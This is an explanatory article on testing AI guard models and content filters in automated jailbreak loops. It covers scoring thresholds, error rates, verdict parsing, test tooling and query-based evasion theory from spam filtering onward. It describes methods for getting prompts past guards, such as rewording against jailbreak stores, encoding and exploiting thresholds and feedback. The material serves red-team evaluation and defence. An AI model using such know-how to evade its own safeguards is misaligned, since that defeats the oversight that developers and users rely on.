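# What it means for a prompt to pass a guard: guard models and content filters in automated attack testing

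## What a guard is and how an automated attack uses its answer

A guard is a model or set of rules, separate from an AI system's main model, that decides whether a prompt, a response or both may go through. Vendors and researchers also call it a guardrail, safety classifier, content filter or moderation model. Most guards are used with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and are meant to stop people from getting help with harmful activities such as making weapons, writing malware or committing fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get such help despite the safeguards.

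Attackers and red teams both automate the search for jailbreaks. Red teams are testers who attack a system on a company's behalf. In both cases, software writes prompts, submits them in large numbers and uses the results to write more. The easiest result to record is whether the guard let a prompt pass. That result is also easy to misread, because the guard may have made a mistake or the prompt may have been harmless by the time it reached the guard.

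### Where guards sit

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, describes guards as specialised classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes) that catch harmful requests before they reach the LLM. This is the most common description, but it covers only the screening of requests. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes filters around the model that screen what users send, what the model writes, or both.

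A guard placed before the model can stop a request early, but it has to classify the prompt without the model's answer. If the guard instead checks only the answer, a harmful one can look harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addresses this with an "exchange classifier", which first assesses the prompt alone and then continuously assesses the output, as the model writes it, together with the prompt. The same classifier can often do either job. *HarmAug-Guard*, a small open classifier, assesses a prompt alone or, if it also receives a response, the two together. Models that reason at length before answering also produce a reasoning trace that a guard can check, and *TRACE* (2026) tests 18 guards separately on prompts, reasoning traces and responses.

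Some systems stack several checks. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first compares a prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, then with summaries of jailbreak strategies from 30 research papers. The prompt goes to the main model only if neither comparison raises a flag, and another component then examines the reply. In this system, "it got past the guard" could mean that the prompt passed the first comparison, both comparisons, or all three checks.

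A block by a guard is different from a refusal by the main model. Developers train most LLMs to decline some requests, and a model that declines does so in ordinary text, often with reasons or an alternative. An input guard acts before the model writes anything. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guards such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma in front of medical and general-purpose LLMs. Blocked queries returned a standard refusal, and one of the benchmark's quality scores fell sharply because the model could not write a refusal that addressed the question.

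Testers need to know whether the guard or the model stopped an attack, which is not always clear from outside. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* separates three cases: a classifier's intervention returns the stop reason "refusal", invalid input returns an error code, and the model's own refusal arrives as normal text. But in Anthropic's billing guide for its model Fable 5, classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both carry the stop reason "refusal", and a category field identifies the classifier. If the billing guide's description applies to the model under test, a tester who counts every "refusal" stop reason as a guard block will also count the model's own refusals.

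### Score, threshold and verdict

Many guards produce a number first and a decision second. The number is the score, $s(x)$ for an input $x$; the cut-off is the threshold, $t$; and the final yes-or-no decision is the verdict. The rule is

$$\text{block } x \text{ if } s(x) \ge t, \text{ otherwise let it pass.}$$

In HarmAug-Guard, the score is the estimated probability that the input is unsafe. By default, an input passes only if it scores below 0.5. Whoever runs the guard can lower this threshold to catch more borderline content, or raise it to block fewer harmless inputs.

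Commercial filters often use a few levels instead of a fine scale, and the levels measure different things in different filters. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a filter that classifies content as harmful with no, low, medium or high confidence. At the setting "High", it blocks anything it classifies as harmful with at least low confidence, and at "Low" it blocks only what it classifies as harmful with high confidence. Microsoft's default text filters on Azure measure severity instead, with a threshold of "medium" for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. A confidence threshold could therefore block a mild insult that the filter recognises with near certainty, while a severity threshold could let it through.

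Guards also differ in whether they return scores. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), its moderation model returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic block, which leaves the decision to block to the developer's application. It also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. *WildGuard*, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives yes-or-no answers without scores on whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful.

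A threshold that works well on one set of prompts may work less well on another. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found that a guard called Jev gave much higher average scores to the harmful prompts in the test set AdvBench than to those in another, XSTest. A threshold that stops nearly all of AdvBench could therefore let through a much larger share of the harmful prompts in XSTest.

### Two kinds of error

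Young defines the two errors in the usual way. A false negative is a harmful prompt that the guard allows, and a false positive is a harmless prompt that the guard refuses. A false negative is a miss, because the guard passes an input that it should block under its policy. A false positive can be called a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that pass, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guard blocks.

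The balance between misses and false alarms varies a lot across guards. On the same items and labels, *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured a miss rate of 50.2% and a false-alarm rate of 3.8% for ShieldGemma 9B, compared with 10.9% and 13.1% for WildGuard 7B. Chang and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 blocked 0.1% of 1,000 benign prompts, but flagged either the prompt or the reply in only 72% of jailbreak attempts against the model ChatGLM3-6B.

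The rates also depend on the test. Mozilla.ai's documentation lists a false-alarm rate for WildGuard of 1.2% on XSTest and 78.9% on OR-Bench, though both sets are designed to catch overcautious systems. WildGuard therefore hardly has a single false-alarm rate. The same is true of miss rates, which an adaptive attacker tries to raise. Some attackers want false alarms instead. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks that make a guard reject benign requests, where a block counts as success.

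For a guard, "positive" means that a prompt was flagged. For a judge, the model, rule or person that decides whether an attack attempt succeeded, it means that the attack worked. So a guard's false positive is a harmless prompt that it blocked, while a judge's false positive is a failed attack that it counted as a success. "Few false positives" in a paper may therefore mean that a guard rarely blocks harmless prompts or that a judge rarely inflates the results. "Success" is also ambiguous. Chang and colleagues report a "detection success rate", which measures the guard's success, while most attack papers report an attack success rate, which measures the attacker's.

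### The parts of an attack loop

An attack loop has four parts. A generator, usually an LLM, writes candidate prompts. A target, which may be the guard alone or a whole system with a guard and a main model, receives them. A judge grades the result. An update step uses the grade to change what the generator produces next. When the grade is a number that the loop tries to increase, it is called a reward.

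In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) find that most attacks that adapt to a defence follow this cycle, and their examples differ mainly in the update. In their reinforcement-learning attack, an LLM suggests prompts and receives scores, and training adjusts its weights to make higher-scoring suggestions more likely. Their search attack uses a genetic algorithm in which an LLM makes the mutations. Human red-teamers follow the same cycle but do the update mentally. *DREAM* (2025), which attacks AI agents through chains of actions, adds a search tree to the cycle, so that after repeated failures on one path the software returns to an earlier choice and tries another path.

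The judge steers the search while it runs and decides afterwards what counts as a success, but different components can do these two jobs. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) separates them in one of its attacks, where a scorer inside the loop guides the search and a panel decides the results. Between two rounds of testing, the scorer changed from a strong outside model to the attacking model itself, but the panel stayed the same. In such a design, an attacking model that scores its own attempts too generously can waste queries, but its scores do not directly enter the final count.

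*DARWIN* (2026) splits the grading differently. One judge checks whether the rewritten prompt still requests the original harmful goal. A prompt about preventing or criticising the harm does not qualify. Another judge rates the model's reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, full compliance with the harmful goal, counts as a jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues also checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

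If an attack loop scores prompts by the guard's verdict, the guard is both the target and the judge. Any prompt that passes counts as a success, and the loop never checks whether the prompt still asks for anything harmful.

### What the loop gets to see

An attacker can get three levels of feedback from a guard. With access to the guard's internals ("white-box" access), the attacker can inspect its parameters and calculate which changes to an input would lower the score. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees each input's score but not the guard's internals. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the verdict. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the last two terms in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

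Suppose a guard blocks prompts that score above 0.5, and three versions of a prompt score 0.97, 0.81 and 0.55. An attacker who can see the scores knows that the third version is close to passing. An attacker who sees only verdicts learns that all three were blocked and has no reason to prefer any of them. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that researchers consider the verdict-only setting the most practical to study, because real applications typically return only a label.

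Deployed LLM services do not quite fit that description, since many of them add a reason. When content exceeds the severity threshold, Microsoft's Azure service returns an error that names the category of harm. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a one-sentence explanation. The category can also be empty, and the block can come halfway through an answer. These responses give more than one bit of information, though they don't include a score. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that AWS replaces blocked content with a set message. It also describes a "detect mode" that shows the customer the guard's confidence levels without blocking anything. All of this information goes to developers, who choose what the users of their finished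 apps see.

If the developer has switched on Anthropic's automatic fallback, a request that one model's classifier declines can go straight to another model, and the caller receives an answer. A loop that treats any answer as a pass would then record a pass even though the first guard blocked the request. The response does include a marker showing the switch. Anthropic also warns that harmless work in security, biology or machine learning can trigger the classifiers, so a block does not prove that the prompt was harmful.

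### From a pass to a jailbreak that works everywhere

People who report on guards often run together four claims of very different strength:

- The prompt passed. The guard did not block it, whatever it was.
- The pass was a miss. The guard's own policy called for a block.
- The miss led to a confirmed success. The system went on to deliver harmful content or a harmful action, and something more reliable than the attack loop itself checked this.
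- The same strategy works on many questions.

In an invented example, far more prompts pass the guard than succeed as attacks. A loop submits 1,000 prompts. Rewriting has made 600 of them harmless, and the other 400 still carry the harmful request. The guard misses 5% of the harmful prompts and passes 99% of the harmless ones, which gives 20 misses and 594 correct passes. Misses are therefore 3.3% of the 614 passes. If the model gives useful answers to half of the misses, there are 10 confirmed successes.

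So in the same run, 61% of prompts got past the guard and 1% produced something harmful. If a loop declared every pass a success, 10 of its 614 declared successes would be real, a precision of 1.6%.

The general formula uses the share of prompts that are still harmful, $h$, the miss rate, $m$, and the false-alarm rate, $f$:

$$\text{share of passes that are misses} = \frac{hm}{hm + (1-h)(1-f)}$$

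Both the pass rate and the number of misses depend on $h$, which can't be determined from the guard's verdicts. If the drift goes further, so that only 100 of the 1,000 prompts remain harmful, the guard passes 896 prompts, of which 5 are misses. The pass rate rises from 61% to 90%, while the number of misses falls by three quarters. With no drift, the guard would pass only 50 prompts, all of them misses. A loop that used the pass rate as its reward would therefore rank the run with the fewest misses first and the run with the most misses last.

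The invented guard is also fairly accurate. The table keeps the mix of 400 harmful and 600 harmless prompts but uses the error rates that Safety-Flag measured for four real guards.

| Guard | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Passes per 1,000 | Misses among them | Share of passes that are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5.0% | 1.0% | 614 | 20 | 3.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% | 565 | 44 | 7.7% |
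| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% | 555 | 67 | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% | 709 | 138 | 19.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% | 778 | 201 | 25.8% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because prompts from an attack loop would probably produce different error rates from benchmark items. Still, a pass from ShieldGemma would be about eight times as likely to be a miss as a pass from the invented guard, but roughly three in four of ShieldGemma's passes would still be harmless prompts.

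Real experiments show the same narrowing. Chang and colleagues took 1,440 jailbreak prompts and had a language model reword each one until it no longer resembled the store of known jailbreaks, for up to 20 rounds. Of these, 232 got past that first comparison, 48 got past the whole input side, and 20 produced a jailbreak of the main model. Counting only the prompts that passed the first comparison would give more than eleven times as many bypasses as jailbreaks. For the 28 prompts that passed the input side without producing a jailbreak, the model may have refused, or the rewording may have removed the harmful request. The paper's automatic evaluator has a label for each outcome: "refusal", and "safe" for a reply that neither refuses nor contains enough harmful content to count as a "jailbreak".

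Even a count of confirmed successes can mislead if its denominator isn't stated. Attack success rate (ASR) should be the share of attack goals, not prompts, that a stated judge marks as achieved within a stated number of attempts. Suppose the invented loop was working on 50 harmful questions. Its ASR would be 2% if all 10 confirmed successes were answers to the same question, and 20% if they were answers to 10 different ones.

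Neither figure would establish a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most or all of a set of harmful questions in a domain. The ten successes might have come from ten unrelated strategies, each of which works on only one question. To test for a universal jailbreak, a tester would have to run one strategy, unchanged, on all 50 questions.

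## Ten open guard models on one test set: turning output into pass or block

Calculating a guard's miss rate requires first classifying each of its outputs as a pass or a block. Many open guards are language models that output text, so this step takes some work. In November 2025, Young did this for ten guards on the same 1,445 prompts. The guards were models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, and a community version of Llama Guard.

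Most of the harmful prompts came from two public collections of jailbreaks. The benchmark JailbreakBench supplied plainly harmful requests, and OpenAssistant, a set of ordinary conversations, supplied most of the benign prompts. Young also wrote 145 new prompts, 135 of which a guard was supposed to block. Many of these put the request in a professional setting, such as research or a corporate security check. The results cover 935 harmful and 510 benign prompts, although the sources listed in the paper add up to 610 benign prompts.

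Each guard received each prompt once, with instructions suited to that model. Randomness was set low (temperature 0.1), and output was limited to 128 tokens, or word pieces. Rules then searched the output for a verdict. Some guards answer "Yes" or "No", some put the yes or no inside a score tag, and some write a label such as "Safety: Unsafe". The rules also looked for keywords that suggest refusal or permission. The rules have to fit the guard because "Yes" means block if the guard was asked whether the prompt is harmful, but pass if it was asked whether the prompt is safe.

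| Guard | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts passed | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
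| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% | 94.3% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 44.8% | 89.8% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| LlamaGuard 7B (community) | 4.5% | 99.4% | not given | not given |

Young emphasizes the drop between the last two columns most, and suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones. But the two columns aren't directly comparable, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passes nearly everything will therefore score much higher on the public set, even if it is equally bad at spotting harm in both.

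The published percentages allow a rough correction. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, depending on how it handled the 10 benign prompts, so its 26-point drop mostly disappears. Qwen3Guard's drop remains, from about 90% of the harmful public prompts to at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

Some of those passes may not have been misses. In one of the new prompts, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the company's vendor database. A company might well want its own assistant to block that request, but a general guard policy on violence, weapons and hate doesn't obviously cover it. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), which shows that they shared a standard, but the guards' policies may not include that standard.

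The same problem may explain part of Llama Guard's high miss rate. The guard failed to flag 78% of the harmful prompts in this test, whereas Safety-Flag measured a miss rate of 34.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Llama Guard's policy lists kinds of harmful content and may not cover a role-play instruction that asks for nothing harmful by itself. Role-play jailbreaks were common among the 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guards got wrong.

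The instructions around the prompt can also affect a guard's accuracy. Young reran five of the guards with seven templates each. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, and its best result came with a template written for another guard.

### Outputs with no verdict in them

Two of the guards sometimes answered harmful prompts instead of classifying them, writing the requested social engineering script or disinformation article. Young calls this "helpful mode" and found it in 13.6% of Nemotron's responses and 11.1% of Granite Guardian 3.2's. Young counted these responses with an automatic check for long, conversational outputs and confirmed only a sample by hand.

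This probably happens because developers build such guards by further training a chat model, and some prompts bring back the chat model's behaviour. People who write guard templates seem to expect this. One default template in Mozilla.ai's *Prompt & Content Catalog* tells the model not to try to answer the user's query.

Young considers helpful mode worse than an ordinary miss because the guard produces new harmful text. That is true if the text reaches someone. In most applications, though, only a program reads the guard's output, so the practical effect depends on what the program does when it can't find a verdict.

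For Granite Guardian 3.2 the answer makes a very large difference. It flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and passed 12.5%, which leaves 37.6% with apparently no readable verdict. On the benign prompts it passed 65.7% and blocked 25.7%, which leaves 8.6%. The guard's error rates then depend on how a tester counts the remainder:

| Unreadable output counts as | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
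| A pass | 50.1% | 25.7% |
| A block | 12.5% | 34.3% |
| An error, left out of the count | 20.0% | 28.1% |

So the same outputs could support a claim that the guard misses half of all harmful prompts or an eighth. Young's figures mix two of these conventions. The paper gives a 96.8% "success rate" for attacks framed as corporate business, but this is the share of outputs that were not correct blocks. The guards allowed 87.3% of the corporate-business prompts.

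In a running application, the cautious choice is to block an input when the guard's verdict can't be read. Mozilla.ai's software for running guards does this for WildGuard and adds a "parse failure" mark to the record, and its page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the same rule for OpenAI's open guard. Without the mark, a guard that wrote only gibberish would appear to stop every attack.

In a test, I would count unreadable outputs separately and then apply the rule of the application in question.

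An attack loop that finds prompts that make the guard's output unreadable has found a weakness if the application lets those prompts through, but the prompts are useless to an attacker if the application blocks them.

### One attack family, two thresholds

Young's rules worked on words, so they needed no threshold. When a guard returns a score, someone also has to choose the threshold that separates pass from block. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, fast guard that turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. A classifier then uses those numbers to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. The default threshold is 0.25.

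The test included 60 prompts from DrAttack, a family of attacks that hide a harmful request inside a harmless-looking structure. At 0.25 the guard caught none of them. At 0.03 it caught all 60, and in between the catch rate changed quickly:

| Threshold | DrAttack prompts caught |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% |
| 0.04 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 58% |
| 0.06 | 33% |
| 0.07 and above | 0% |

An attacker could therefore report a 100% bypass rate and a defender a 0% bypass rate for the same prompts and guard.

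Ahmed and colleagues report that at the lower threshold of 0.03, the guard blocked none of 2,000 benign prompts, the highest of which scored 0.027. This does not fit with their other results. At 0.25, the guard had a precision of 95.2% (the share of its blocks that were correct) and caught 95.9% of harmful prompts, which implies that it blocked roughly 5% or 6% of the benign ones. Lowering a threshold can only add blocks, so the false-alarm rate at 0.03 should be at least that high on the same prompts. The paper also gives most DrAttack scores as 0.019 to 0.023, which is below the threshold that reportedly caught them all.

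The lower threshold's false positive rate in real use is therefore unknown. The benign prompts were also fairly easy, being general questions and tasks from the test set AlpacaEval. A better test would include harmless prompts that mention educational purposes, as students and researchers often do, because Ahmed and colleagues associate that phrasing with DrAttack. As a compromise, the paper suggests keeping the threshold at 0.25 for most prompts and rechecking at 0.03 only those with a suspicious structure.

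Processing a prompt before it reaches the guard can matter as much as the threshold. Reflex-Guard caught all 100 harmful prompts written in Base64, a common way of encoding text, because a first step decoded them. Without that step, it caught 7%.

### How testing tools record what came back

Testers rarely write all of these rules themselves. They use tools such as PyRIT, Microsoft's software for automated attack tests, or Promptfoo, which checks an application's responses against expected results. The two tools handle the same events differently.

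| Event | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|
| A guard blocks the prompt | Marks the response "blocked" and scores it as a refusal | Records a flag, if the connection to the service supplies one |
| The model refuses in text | Asks a language model whether the reply is a refusal | Offers a separate refusal check |
| Timeout or rate limit | Records an error | Advises testers to return an error, which skips the grading |
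| Empty reply | Retries, then raises an error | Needs some output before it can grade an expected block |

PyRIT counts a filtered response as a refusal without using a judge, according to Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer*. An off-topic reply can also count as a refusal, but only if the scorer is given the attack's objective. Microsoft's *Exception Handling Guidelines* tell developers to retry after missing replies and rate limits, but not after content-filter blocks.

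DefectDojo's *PyRIT*, a guide to importing PyRIT results into a security-tracking program, lists four final outcomes: success, failure, undetermined and error. A timeout counts as an error and provides no evidence about the target. A guard's block and a model's refusal can both be recorded as "failure", so a tester has to check the individual responses to find out which one stopped the attack.

Promptfoo's conventions are easier to misread. According to Promptfoo's *Guardrails*, its "guardrails" check passes whenever the response contains no flag, even if it contains no guard data. The opposite check, for attacks that a guard should stop, fails when guard data is missing. Missing data therefore makes a guard look good in tests of harmless prompts and bad in tests of attacks, although neither result shows that a guard ran.

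Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that Google's Vertex AI service can skip its guard, Model Armor, and still process the prompt if the guard is unavailable. An attack loop would receive an ordinary answer and record a pass, although nothing had screened the prompt. Other services let the operator choose whether this happens. LiteLLM, which connects applications to many AI models, blocks requests by default if a guard called PromptGuard is unreachable, but can be set to allow them.

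Errors can also hide real blocks. When Google AI Studio blocks a prompt outright, Promptfoo treats the response as a provider error and doesn't grade it. A code sample in Promptfoo's *Handling Multiple Response Types* can cause the opposite mistake, because it labels every response that has HTTP error code 400 as "blocked by guardrail". Services also use that code for badly formed requests, so a bug in the tester's software could make a guard look more effective than it is.

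A flag is not necessarily a block, since some guards can run in a detect-only mode. Promptfoo has an optional setting for attack tests that counts any flag as a successful defence. According to its documentation, this setting would hide a real bypass if the guard were in detect-only mode.

The scanner garak sends prompts to a target and uses programs called detectors to score the replies. By default, a score of 0.5 or higher is a "hit", according to garak's *Scan evaluation*. *Reporting* describes a log that separates attempts that never reached the target, attempts with a response but no evaluation, and attempts with both, so an ungraded response can be told apart from a failed attack.

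The attack success rate also depends on which attacks are in the denominator. *Scoring attacks*, from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing AI agents, excludes attacks that end in an error. If 10 of 100 attacks succeed and 20 time out, the rate is 12.5% under this rule and 10% if the timeouts count as failed attacks. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, for the testing framework Inspect, keeps empty replies and refusals in the denominator with a score of zero, but records malfunctions such as network failures as errors.

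Tools also differ in what they mean by "passed". In Strands Agents it means that the agent withstood the attack, while in Promptfoo's guardrails check it means that the guardrail returned no flag, so an attack prompt that passes is one the guardrail missed.

### Guards that return a typed decision

In autumn 2026 several companies released models that avoid the parsing problem by not writing text. The first to attract much attention was Jev, which the startup TypeSafe AI released on September 15. A developer sends it some data and a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. Goldstuck reports in *Signpost* that OpenAI, AWS and Cloudflare had all announced similar products by October 1. Red Hat soon compared Jev with its own guards in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026).

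A guard of this kind can't comply with a request for a disinformation article, because it has no way to write one, but it can still be wrong. According to PromptQL's *What Is Jev AI?*, from a company that builds Jev into its product, Jev typically fails by picking the wrong option from the list. Attackers can also supply plenty of irrelevant information, which lowers Jev's accuracy according to Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*. The same article says Jev remains open to adversarial attacks.

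The developer also still has to choose the threshold. TypeSafe suggests acting automatically when confidence is above 0.9 and sending cases below 0.5 to a person, according to PromptQL's *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?* Those figures are for business decisions generally, and a guard may need quite different ones.

TypeSafe says it trains Jev to give calibrated probabilities. If a guard is calibrated, about 5% of the prompts that score 0.05 are harmful. But this depends on the mix of prompts. An attack loop keeps the prompts that score low and discards the rest, so a harmful prompt it keeps may score 0.05 only because the search worked. Even without an attacker, the earlier finding that Jev's scores differed greatly between AdvBench and XSTest is a reason for caution in treating them as probabilities.

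### What a test report has to state

Guard testing has no common standard, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes. Until it has one, each test report needs to give enough detail for someone else to get the same verdicts from the same prompts.

A test report should include the exact model version and the full policy text, or the full question and list of answers for a model like Jev. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard that reads the developer's own policy each time it classifies something, so two testers could run identical copies and get different results for the same prompt because their policies differ. The report should also include the prompt template and any decoding or other processing done before classification. For hosted guards whose settings can change, Promptfoo recommends recording the settings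 version with every result.

The report should state the threshold, even if the tester left it at the default, and the rule for turning output into a verdict, including the limit on output length. gpt-oss-safeguard gives its reasoning first, so a limit of 128 tokens could cut it off before the verdict. If the guard's output can vary between runs, readers also need to know how many times the tester ran each prompt.

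Finally, the report should give separate counts for unreadable outputs, empty replies, timeouts and skipped checks, and state whether each stayed in the denominator. Publishing the guard's raw outputs would be even better, because readers who disagree with the tester's rules could apply their own.

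## From spam filters to impossibility proofs: what yes-or-no answers allow

Once a tester has defined what counts as a pass, a guard effectively answers yes or no, and an attacker can query it repeatedly. Researchers first studied how much such answers reveal in spam filters. A spammer can open a test account, send messages to it and see which arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries a spammer needs to find a message that passes and still serves the spammer's purpose, whereas earlier theory had assumed that the attacker knew the filter perfectly.

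### The cheapest message that passes

In their setup, a message $x$ is a list of features, such as which words it contains. The filter serves as a query oracle: the attacker can submit any $x$ and learns only whether it passes. The attacker also has an adversarial cost function, $a(x)$, which measures how much worse a message is for the attacker's purpose than the ideal one, $x^a$. For a spammer, the ideal message is the best sales pitch, and the cost adds up the changes made to it:

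$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

Here $a_i$ is the penalty for changing feature $i$. Lowd and Meek expect changing the product's name to carry a higher penalty than changing most other words. If every penalty is 1, which they call a "uniform cost", the function equals the number of changed words.

The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that passes. Success means finding a passing message within a factor $k$ of the cheapest one:

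$$x \text{ passes, and } a(x) \le k \cdot \min_{x' \text{ passes}} a(x')$$

The attacker must also do this with polynomially many queries. Roughly, the number of queries can grow as a fixed power of the number of features and the size of the filter's description, but it must not double with each added feature.

In this definition, a message has to pass the filter, but the attacker's aim is to keep its cost low. Lowd and Meek mention an extreme case in which every message has the same cost. The attacker then needs no queries, because the passing message it started with is already as good as any other. An attack loop that gives every pass the same reward has this cost function, so a harmless prompt that passes, such as "hello", is an optimal solution.

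A toy filter shows the difference. Suppose a spam message contains three words that the filter counts: the product's name (weight 2.0), "free" (1.5) and "pills" (1.0). The filter blocks any message whose weights total 4.0 or more. The spammer incurs a penalty of 10 for removing the name and 1 for removing either of the other words.

| Word removed | Score | Verdict | Cost to the spammer |
|---|---|---|---|
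| None | 4.5 | Block | 0 |
| Product's name | 2.5 | Pass | 10 |
| "free" | 3.0 | Pass | 1 |
| "pills" | 3.5 | Pass | 1 |

Removing any one word gives a pass, so the filter's verdict is the same for all three edits. But the message without the product's name sells nothing. Its cost is ten times that of the lowest-cost pass, so it fails the definition for any $k$ below 10. Seeing the scores would make a careless attacker more likely to choose this useless message, because it has the lowest score of the three.

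### What the spam theorems established

Lowd and Meek proved their main results for linear filters, which add up weights as the toy filter does. If the features can take any real value, an attacker can use polynomially many queries to find a passing message whose cost is within a factor of $k = 1 + \varepsilon$ of the minimum, for any positive $\varepsilon$. If each feature is on or off, such as whether a word is present, the attacker can get within a factor of 2 when every change has the same cost.

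The result for on/off features is more surprising, because the attacker can find a good message without knowing whether a given word can ever change the verdict. Lowd and Meek also proved that even deciding this is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it.

They also tested the attack on two linear filters, which they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by the recipients. They set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail and simulated 1,000 attacks for each combination of filter and word list. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half of the messages found were within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and the worst was 50% above it.

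These figures leave out the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which the simulated spammer never found a single feature that changed the verdict. The experiment also used the uniform cost, so "cost" means the number of words changed, which was 723 in one case. The experiment did not measure whether a message with that many changes would still work as an advertisement.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to filters in which either the blocked messages or the passing ones form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear filters qualify, and so does a filter that passes everything within a certain distance of typical mail. Reconstructing the boundary of a convex region can take exponentially many queries, but an attacker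 needs only one good message and can leave most of the boundary unexplored. Nelson and colleagues showed that, under Lowd and Meek's cost function, polynomially many queries are enough to find a passing message whose cost is within any chosen factor of the minimum.

This depends heavily on how the attacker measures cost. Suppose that the blocked region is convex and the attacker uses ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a filter with $D$ features, the number of queries in the worst case is then at least

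$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

Suppose a filter has 1,000 features, and an attacker would accept a message up to twice the minimum distance from the ideal one ($\varepsilon = 1$) but at first knows that minimum only to within a factor of 1,000. If distance is the sum of the changes, 8,000 queries are enough. If it is straight-line distance, no method can guarantee success with fewer than about $10^{62}$, even though the family of filters and the yes-or-no answers are the same.

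### Proofs that some prompt always gets through

More recently, theorists have claimed more broadly that guards of certain kinds can never stop every harmful prompt. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. The proof, by NIST scientist Vassilev (2025) in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Under that theorem, any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

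Vassilev assumes that prompts can have any length and argues that a policy therefore blocks infinitely many of them, because adding a harmless opening to a blocked prompt produces a longer prompt that the policy should also block. A "checker" accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. The theorem is that every checker leaves some true statement unverified. A second version of the theorem covers real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length.

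I don't think the conclusion about guardrails follows. The unverifiable statement in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is of length > $n$", where $x$ is a prompt. This concerns how far a program could compress the prompt, which a guard doesn't need to know to block it. Vassilev even takes $x$ from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. A guard with the single rule "block everything" is also a counterexample to the broad claim, because it is finite and no prompt gets past it, even though it is useless.

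*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) states the argument more precisely. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the policy together as $x$. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. Hasan proves that any fixed, sound proof system cannot prove the statement "$x$ complies with the policy and $K(x) > n$" once $n$ is large enough.

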